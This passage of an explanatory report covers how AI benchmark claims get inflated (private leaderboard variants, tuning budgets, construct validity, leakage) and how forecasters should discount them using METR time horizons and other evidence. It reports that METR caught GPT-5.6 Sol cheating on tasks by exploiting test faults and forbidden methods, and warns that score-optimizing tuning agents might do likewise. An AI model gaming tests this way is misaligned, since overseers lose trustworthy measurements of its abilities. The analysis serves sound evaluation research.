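$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

of its contests, leaving ties aside. A lead of 50 points means winning about 57% of the time.

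A company can enter several unreleased variants of a model on a leaderboard under code names, see their ratings privately and release the one that did best. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) sampled contests from January to March 2025 and identified ten private variants from Google and 27 from Meta. Meta's were all tested in the month before it released Llama 4. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images.

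The size of the rating gain from choosing the best of several variants is in dispute. Singh and colleagues simulated variants whose true strength varied around 1,200 points, and report that the best of 20 would gain about 50 points. Elsewhere they report a gain of about 100 points from only ten variants. More variants should produce a larger gain, so these figures cannot both describe the same simulation.

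LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulated gain depends on how much the variants differ, and that the researchers had chosen this amount arbitrarily. It estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes come in.

LMArena's estimate is close to what luck alone would produce. After 3,000 votes in evenly matched contests against opponents with known ratings, the standard error of a rating is roughly 6 points. The highest-rated of 50 identical models would therefore be rated about 14 points too high. The larger estimates from Singh and colleagues also include real differences between variants, which new votes would not remove.

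The two sides therefore disagree partly about what counts as inflation. LMArena argues that helping a company find its best model is a benefit, which is fair if the rating is only meant to measure what Arena's voters like. But a company that uses the rating to claim general ability has picked the variant those voters like best, and that variant may have no such advantage elsewhere. Even if the rating is perfectly accurate, this could be what Whiteson and colleagues, writing about RL, called overfitting to the evaluation.

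Singh and colleagues also ran two small tests on the real leaderboard. In the first, they entered the same 8-billion-parameter model twice, and it received ratings of 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. LMArena objected, correctly, that the confidence intervals overlap, and a gap of this size between identical models is unremarkable. But a company exploits this noise when it keeps the higher rating. In the second test, two different variants of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, a gap of about two standard errors, with nine models between them.

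Companies can also learn from the conversations their models have on Arena. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from none to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model gained little on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and a language model as the judge, so the result does not show how much a model would gain with human voters.

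Both groups have an interest in the outcome, since many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena runs the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues describe private testing as an unstated policy that favoured a few companies, while LMArena says that it published its rules in March 2024 and that any developer could take part. The study found no private models from academic laboratories.

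Private testing continues under clearer rules. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* policy, last updated in April 2026, allows every company to test several variants, subject to capacity. A privately tested model's rating stays "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the model after its release. This should remove most of the luck from the final rating, but it does not correct for a company choosing the variant that suits Arena best. The policy also does not commit Arena to publishing how many variants each company tried.

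### Claims broader than the test

A developer can report every setting and still claim too much if the benchmark measures something narrower than its name suggests. This is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its designers say it measures. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at major conferences.

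Of the papers, 78% defined the ability they wanted to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% gave evidence that their benchmark measured that ability, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

They use GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, to show how a claim can go further than its evidence. They consider it a generally valid test of school maths, but its developers also present it as a test of reasoning. A model could become much better at arithmetic word problems without reasoning any better about law or medicine. Anyone who reads "reasoning" in an announcement therefore has to check whether the evidence covers more than maths.

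The source of the questions can narrow a test in less obvious ways. The AIME competition does not allow calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with. Bean and colleagues note that a high AIME score would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers. In more than a quarter of the benchmarks they reviewed, the developers chose at least some questions because they were easy to obtain.

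When two expert reviewers coded the same paper, their agreement was only moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), so small differences between the percentages mean little. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing them at one of these conferences.

### When an unreported choice changes the result

These audits all measure disclosure, so an experiment is still needed to show whether an unreported choice affected the score. Moghadasi and Ghaderi stress that a paper with an audit score of 0.20 may describe careful work. For instance, two developers might omit the temperature setting from their reports of the same test because both used the default, in which case reporting it would change nothing.

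Pineau and colleagues cite an attempt to replicate the results of 255 papers. It succeeded for 85% of the papers whose researchers helped and 4% of those whose researchers did not reply. The gap suggests that many papers leave out something a reader needs. But researchers with sound results may also be more willing to help, and a result could be correct even if an outsider failed to reproduce it.

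Data leakage is a clearer case of hidden errors that changed conclusions. It occurs when information a model should not have, such as part of the test data, gets into its training. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, collected reports of such errors affecting 329 papers in 17 fields that use machine learning. They also re-examined studies predicting civil wars, where every paper that claimed complex models were better than logistic regression, a much older and simpler method, failed to reproduce because of leakage. They had to redo the analyses to discover this because the papers did not describe their methods in enough detail.

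The 96.5% of results with missing settings are not necessarily wrong, and full disclosure does not prove that the choices were harmless. DQN's developers, for example, disclosed their rule about lost lives but did not measure its effect.

### Checklists, budgets and preregistration

Checklists take little effort and suit the problem Moghadasi and Ghaderi found, which was omission rather than deception. They propose having the harness record its own settings, cost and failures at the end of each run. This took about 30 lines of code in each of two existing harnesses. Automatic records are more reliable than an author's memory, but a developer who runs a test 20 times can still publish only the best run and its record.

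A declared tuning budget deals with that problem more directly. *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (2025) recommends that baselines ideally get the same tuning as the new method. For tuning algorithms, it also suggests a comparison with random search given two, four or ten times as many trials. This could show, for example, that a new tuner performs about as well as random search with four times as many trials. Omi and colleagues suggest 25 to 50 trials per algorithm as a practical compromise.

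Developers who tune by hand can report roughly how many configurations they tried, even if they can't give an exact number. A range such as "between 20 and 50" would give readers most of what they need to estimate the winner's curse. It is harder to account for what developers learned from earlier projects and for settings they borrowed from other people's tuning, because a count of trials in the latest project includes neither.

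Preregistration means publishing a plan for a study before seeing its results. It is common in some other sciences but seems to be rare in AI evaluation. No benchmark in the database compiled by Reuel and colleagues had a link to a preregistered plan, but the field for this link was new, so an empty field is weak evidence that no plan existed.

The usual objection is that engineers cannot specify exploratory work in advance, which is true of development. When DQN's developers noticed that skipping frames made the lasers in Space Invaders invisible, they had to find a solution that no sensible plan could have listed beforehand. Requiring them to stick to their first design would have made the agent worse without teaching anyone anything.

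But the objection is much weaker against preregistering the final test. Developers can explore freely, freeze the system, and then publish the tasks, number of seeds, scoring rule and baseline budgets before they run it. Bellemare and colleagues came close to this by using separate games for development and testing. If the system fails, the developers can return to exploring, but they will need new test tasks for the next attempt. This is difficult where environments are scarce or one training run is extremely expensive. A company could also register several tests and draw attention only to the one that went well, which readers can catch only if the registry is public.

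An independent test operator can close part of that loophole because it sees every attempt. Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish the scores of all variants permanently and suggest limiting each company to three private variants at a time. Companies may reasonably object to publishing the scores of products they never released. Arena could instead show the number of private variants beside each rating, which would reveal little about those products and let readers estimate how much of the rating might be due to selection.

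## Forecasting: how far to discount a generality claim

Forecasters often have to use a generality claim before anyone has retested or audited it. Suppose someone is predicting when AI systems will be able to do most office work, and a developer announces that one system does well on dozens of different tasks. The predicted date may be too early if the forecaster takes the claim at face value, or too late if they dismiss most of it as tuning.

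### The 2017 argument over AlphaGo Zero

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, and Robin Hanson, an economist, had argued for years about whether one AI system could quickly become more capable than the rest of the world combined, an event they called "foom". When DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero in October 2017, they disagreed about what it implied.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took AlphaGo Zero as evidence for fast progress. The program used one neural network, without handcrafted features or human games, and became superhuman after three days of playing against itself. DeepMind had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge, and the program got stronger. Yudkowsky understood Hanson to hold that the need for such knowledge would keep AI from improving quickly in many domains at once. He also understood Hanson to hold that adapting AI to each domain would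 take components from many companies, so no single laboratory would pull far ahead. Yet computer Go had gone from never seriously threatening a professional to far beyond human level in about two years, without any program improving itself.

Yudkowsky acknowledged that AlphaGo was not a general AI and that Go is a closed system that suits self-play. He argued that if progress needs many specialized parts, even a narrow program should not have become so strong so simply.

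Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks. Computers sort lists far better than people do, and linear regression makes superhuman predictions using little more than matrix inversion. People still solve most problems with complicated combinations of such tools, and managing that complexity is most of the difficulty. AlphaGo Zero added one more tool. In Hanson's view, one capable system built mainly on one simple tool was very weak evidence about how complex a system has to be to do most of the tasks in an economy. Better evidence would come from systems that are already broad, such as the human brain.

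Language models have since provided evidence on most of these premises. The evidence on architecture supports Yudkowsky. In comments on Yudkowsky's post, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out that GPT-2 and GPT-3 used a simple, standard design and a lot of computing power, yet beat many specialized methods without extra training for each task. GPT-3 was substantially better than GPT-2 mainly because it was bigger. Kokotajlo added that GPT-3 did not match the best specialized systems on many tasks.

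The evidence is mixed on whether general AI needs human knowledge. AlphaGo Zero discarded it, but language models learn mostly from text that people wrote. One commenter predicted this in 2017, arguing that any general AI would have to get most of its knowledge from people because nobody can work out facts about China the way AlphaGo Zero worked out Go. However, language models absorbed knowledge from thousands of fields with one general training method, and Yudkowsky had doubted that the need for such knowledge would hold AI back for long.

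Hanson was closer to right on whether one project would pull far ahead. Kokotajlo later estimated that GPT-3 had led by a year or two before others decisively passed it. It is harder to judge whether AI needs complex combinations of tools. A harness can still change a model's score enormously, but on ARC-AGI-3 much of the improvement came from general features such as memory rather than parts built for each game.

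Yudkowsky's prediction about simple architectures has held up well, but AlphaGo Zero alone could not have established it. People had given the program the rules of Go and a tree search, and it played only one game. A better test, suggested by a commenter on Hanson's reply, was whether AI systems kept getting more capable over many years without getting more complex. The GPT models are much closer to that kind of evidence.

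### One model, three time horizons

Many recent forecasts start from the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, as calling the time horizon the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model should succeed half the time. METR runs the model six times on each of more than a hundred software tasks and fits a curve to the results. We can write the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$ as

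$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^b}$$

where $h$ is the 50% horizon and $b$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If $b$ is 1, a model with a four-hour horizon succeeds on 50% of four-hour tasks and 80% of one-hour tasks. The horizon measures how difficult a task the model can do, not how long the model can work alone.

METR sensibly guards against overfitting by choosing each model's harness on a small development set of tasks, then running the model on a separate, larger test set. But people still decide how to score the runs, and for one model this decision greatly changed the result.

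In June 2026, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness. Cheating here means exploiting faults in the test or using methods that the task forbids. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
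| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

None of these treatments shows what the model could have done without cheating. Counting the attempts as failures assumes it would have failed, and counting them as successes assumes it would have succeeded. Discarding them avoids both assumptions but leaves no data on several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the interval is so wide. METR warned that none of the three numbers was a robust measurement, and concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly ahead of its rivals.

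The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. To convert this into time, a forecaster needs the rate at which horizons have been growing. METR (2026) estimated that they had doubled every 131 days since 2023, or about every 4.3 months. A 24-fold difference is about 4.6 doublings:

$$\log_2\!\left(\frac{270}{11.3}\right)\times 4.3\text{ months}\approx 20\text{ months}.$$

With METR's faster estimate for the period since 2024, a doubling every 89 days, the difference is about 13 months. At either rate, one scoring choice moved a forecast's starting point by more than a year. The standard method's own interval, from 5 to 40 hours, covers three doublings, or about 13 months.

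This conversion is rough. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, which rules out two of the three estimates. Multiplying the horizon by a given factor is also not always equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly increases between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Tasks of two to 30 minutes are well below GPT-5.6 Sol's range, so this finding affects comparisons with early models more than it affects the 20-month figure.

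### Working out a discount

A forecaster can assess most generality claims in five steps:

1. Identify the kind of claim. It may be about a trained system, a single configuration or a method that works after tuning.
2. List what the developers held out. This could be seeds, questions, whole environments or nothing at all.
3. Estimate how many options they tried. A rough range is enough, because the winner's curse grows slowly with the number of options.
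4. Choose a surviving share from retests of similar claims, and use a range if those retests disagree.
5. Apply separate discounts to the level of performance, its trend over time and the breadth of tasks it covers.

Suppose a company reports that a new way of training agents raises scores by an average of 12 points on ten benchmarks, with the same settings throughout. This is a single-configuration claim. According to an appendix, the developers tuned the settings on seven of the benchmarks, where the average gain was 13.7 points. On the other three, which they ran once at the end, the average gain was 8 points, so the forecaster should start from 8.

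The developers tried about 50 configurations, but those trials could not have directly inflated scores on benchmarks that were not used in them. The forecaster therefore has no reason to discount the 8 points for the winner's curse. If the developers had tuned on all ten benchmarks, the forecaster would have needed to estimate its effect.

The company does not say how carefully it tuned the older method. In the optimizer retests, equal tuning left 10% to 75% of the reported gain, which would be 0.8 to 6 points here. Researchers tend to retest claims they already doubt, so the forecaster might choose a figure in the upper half of that range, such as 50%. That leaves 4 points, a third of the headline figure.

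This procedure makes it easy to count the same problem twice. If a retest used new seeds as well as equal tuning, the share of the gain that survived already excludes the lucky part, so a further deduction for the winner's curse would make the discount too large. It would also be a serious mistake to halve an agent's whole score because half of a method's *advantage* disappeared in a retest.

### Level, trend and breadth

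A level discount lowers the estimate of what a system can do now. A trend discount lowers the estimate of how quickly systems are improving. They have different effects on a forecast, which are easiest to see with time horizons. If the current horizon is $h$ and doubles every $D$ days, it will reach a target $H$ after

$$T=D\log_2\!\left(\frac{H}{h}\right)$$

days. If the true horizon is only $h/c$, the forecast is too early by $D\log_2 c$ days, however distant the target. If the true doubling time is longer than $D$, the error grows with the distance to the target.

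The table starts from a horizon of 12 hours that doubles every 131 days:

| Target | Forecast | Delay if the true horizon is a third as long | Delay if doubling takes 165 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| A month of work (167 hours) | 16 months | 7 months | 4 months |
| A year of work (2,000 hours) | 32 months | 7 months | 8 months |

The 165-day figure is METR's earlier estimate for the same period. METR got the new estimate of 131 days after expanding its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and switching evaluation software. The change in tasks had a much larger effect than the new software. It cut one GPT-4 version's horizon by 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

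When progress is exponential, even a large discount to the current level delays a forecast only a little. Halving a horizon delays it by one doubling time, or about four months. Cutting the horizon to 25% would delay it by nine months. A forecaster therefore learns more about the distant future by narrowing the range for the trend than by deciding whether a model's true horizon is six hours or 12.

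Some evidence suggests that measured trends are more reliable than measured levels. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error could multiply or divide the time horizons by 2.3. Including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. The trend could still be biased if METR hired stronger people to attempt the harder tasks, and the public data are not enough to check this.

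Results on a different set of tasks are similar. *WeirdML Time Horizons* puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 37.7 hours, about three times METR's estimate, and GPT-5 at 14.5 hours, about four times METR's. But its doubling time of 4.8 months is close to METR's 4.3, and the intervals overlap. A forecaster could therefore get nearly the same growth rate from either benchmark without settling which has the right level.

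Performance on ordinary work may be much lower. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons estimated from benchmarks with data on how employees use agents at OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmark trend implied. A constant 33-fold gap would delay a forecast by about 22 months, and the delay would be longer if the gap keeps widening, as Naam believes.

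These ratios probably overstate the difference in ability. Naam's benchmark horizons are converted from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rather than measured directly. Some work requests are also impossible or too vague to complete, a criticism Naam discusses. If 15% of requests are like this, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, so its 80% horizon could be very short even if it is good at long tasks. Still, a forecast of how useful agents will be at work needs to allow for vague requests, because employees will keep making them.

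Breadth needs its own discount because success on one kind of task may be poor evidence about another. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear rules for success. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. According to Epoch AI, a research group, the recent acceleration in progress that it measured may not extend to tasks that are harder to check, because developers can use reinforcement learning most easily where a computer can check the answer.

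In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues looked at some of those harder tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A single breadth discount for "AI" would hide these differences, so a separate forecast for each kind of work is better.

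Sometimes outsiders cannot estimate any of the discounts because the evidence is secret. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though anything from 1.3 to three times as fast would be unsurprising. After seeing this estimate, all the update's forecasters predicted that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown.

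At METR's central estimate, a year of progress at the old rate takes six months, with a range of four to nine months. Anthropic said it made the redactions to keep information from competitors, which gives a forecaster no particular reason to think the hidden evidence is weaker than METR judged after its researchers saw it. The secrecy is therefore a better reason to widen a forecast's range than to move its date later.

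### A Bayesian example

Forecasters can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much a reported success should change a forecast. Suppose "general" means that a method will work without tuning on most new tasks from some stated population. Before reading the report, a forecaster gives the method a 30% chance of being general. If it is general, the chance of the reported success is 90%. Both numbers are illustrative.

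The remaining input is how often a method that is *not* general would produce the same report. If the developers tuned it separately in each environment, they could often make it succeed anyway, so the forecaster might put this at 60%. If they used a single configuration on held-out environments, success would be harder to achieve, and the forecaster might choose 15%. The probability that the method is general is then

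$$\frac{0.3\times0.9}{0.3\times0.9+0.7\times0.6}\approx0.39$$

after the success with per-environment tuning, and

$$\frac{0.3\times0.9}{0.3\times0.9+0.7\times0.15}=0.72$$

after the held-out success. The headline might be identical in both cases, such as "one method succeeds on 20 tasks".

We can also predict whether the method will succeed on another new task without tuning. Suppose a general method succeeds on 90% of such tasks and one that is not general succeeds on 15%. Before the report, the chance of success was about 38%. A report of success with per-environment tuning raises it only to 44%, while a report of held-out success raises it to 69%.

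Selective reporting can remove most of the benefit of a held-out test. Suppose the developers ran five independent held-out tests and would have announced a success on any one of them. A method that is not general has a 15% chance on each, so its chance of at least one success is

$$1-0.85^5\approx0.56.$$

A general method would almost certainly succeed at least once. The probability that the method is general is then only about 0.44, compared with 0.72 if the developers had planned and run a single test. A public count of the tests could therefore help a forecaster more than another decimal place in the score.

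Several successes can justify much more confidence, but only if they are fairly independent. Two independent held-out successes would raise the probability to 94%, but two successes on Atari games would raise it less because they are less independent.

Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed partly about these conditional probabilities. Yudkowsky thought a program like AlphaGo Zero was much more likely in a world where simple architectures produce broad abilities quickly. Hanson expected such tools in either world, so he thought seeing one should hardly change a forecast. Writing down the two probabilities would have shown which numbers they disagreed about, though it would not have settled the dispute.

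### What the forecasting record shows

Forecasters have often been too cautious about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute found in its reviews that past forecasters had underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. Even Yudkowsky admitted losing money by betting against the speed of AlphaGo's progress.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recounts a January 2026 forecast that the best 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours. By early March, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra had concluded that the forecast was much too conservative.

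The estimate for Opus 4.6 was uncertain, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Such a forecast can also be hard to grade. METR's later horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was below Cotra's 20th percentile when METR counted cheating as failure and well above the 80th when it discarded the cheating attempts. That result could not settle the forecast, which was for the best model at the end of the year, but it shows that a scoring choice can make a forecaster look too cautious or too bold.

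Predicting a benchmark score is different from predicting what that score will mean for other work. If developers train models to do well on a benchmark, scores may rise faster than forecasters expect while general ability rises more slowly. Forecasters' record of underestimating benchmark scores is therefore a strong argument against expecting scores to stall, but a weaker one against discounting claims of breadth.

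The Remote Labor Index is better evidence on breadth because it uses real, paid freelance projects. It measures how often people judge an AI agent's work to be at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%.

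In October 2025, a forecaster would have been right to apply a large breadth discount, because models did well on many benchmarks but could complete only one freelance project in 40 to a professional standard. A forecaster who kept the same discount for 13 months would have been badly wrong. In Anthropic's November 2026 comparison, Fable 5.2 met the professional standard on 41% of the projects, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each met it on about 21%. Some discount was still appropriate, because even Fable 5.2 fell short on most of the projects.

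Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster in 2026, from under 1% in March to 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra with the Standard harness. In both cases, a low score on an unfamiliar test was good evidence about the models available then but poor evidence about later ones. Forecasters can reduce this problem by setting a review date for each breadth discount and writing down in advance which result would be enough to lower the discount.

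### AI agents that do the tuning

Discounts for human tuning could also matter less if AI agents take over the tuning. Someone with a new task could ask an agent to choose the learning rate, adjust the harness and run the trials. A tunable-method claim would then be almost as useful to them as a single-configuration claim, because they wouldn't have to hire an expert.

AI companies already use agents for some of this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that coding agents helped the company's researchers write more code and run more experiments. By September, OpenAI said it had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and judged which results to pursue.

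*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs and completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model). An agent with these success rates could watch hundreds of tuning runs for problems, but a person might still have to write the software that makes the method work in a new setting.

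Automated tuning still requires money and trials. Some researchers spent up to $23,000 a day on coding agents, according to the same report. If a method needs a thousand trials in every new environment, having an agent run them saves labour but does not make the method suitable for tasks that allow only one attempt.

Running many more trials would only modestly increase the winner's curse. Going from 50 equally good configurations to 1,000 raises the expected inflation from 2.25 to about 3.24 times the noise in a single score. Cheating could be a worse problem, because an agent that optimizes a score might find a fault in the test instead of a better configuration. GPT-5.6 Sol's results show how much a measurement can depend on how evaluators treat such attempts.

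A forecaster should therefore apply a smaller discount when the developers include the tuning agent in the claim, test the system and agent together on held-out environments, and report the cost. Without such a test, the possibility that agents could do the tuning is a reason to expect faster progress later, but it does not make an existing claim more general.

### Equal scores and unequal work

A breadth discount that is right for one model may be wrong for another, even when the two have similar benchmark scores. Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and published the results in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). Its staff graded the outputs by hand against the standard they expect of employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two models were roughly tied on Epoch's benchmark index.

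None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempts and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which would be a serious weakness in an agent that had to choose between its own tuning results and someone else's.

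This was a small test at one organization, and another employer might find a smaller gap or prefer GPT-6.2 Astra. It doesn't contradict the Remote Labor Index, because a model can improve quickly at freelance projects and still fall short of what Epoch expects from its researchers. A company that buys finished designs from freelancers has good reason to expect rapid change, while a research group should be more careful about assuming the same model can replace its staff.

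When the question is about one kind of work, a forecaster can follow Epoch's example and collect a few dozen representative tasks, keep them private, and run each new model on them with the same harness. The first results estimate current performance, and results from later models show the trend. A few dozen tasks are too few to detect small differences, but they could reveal a gap as large as the one Epoch found, which the benchmark index did not show.
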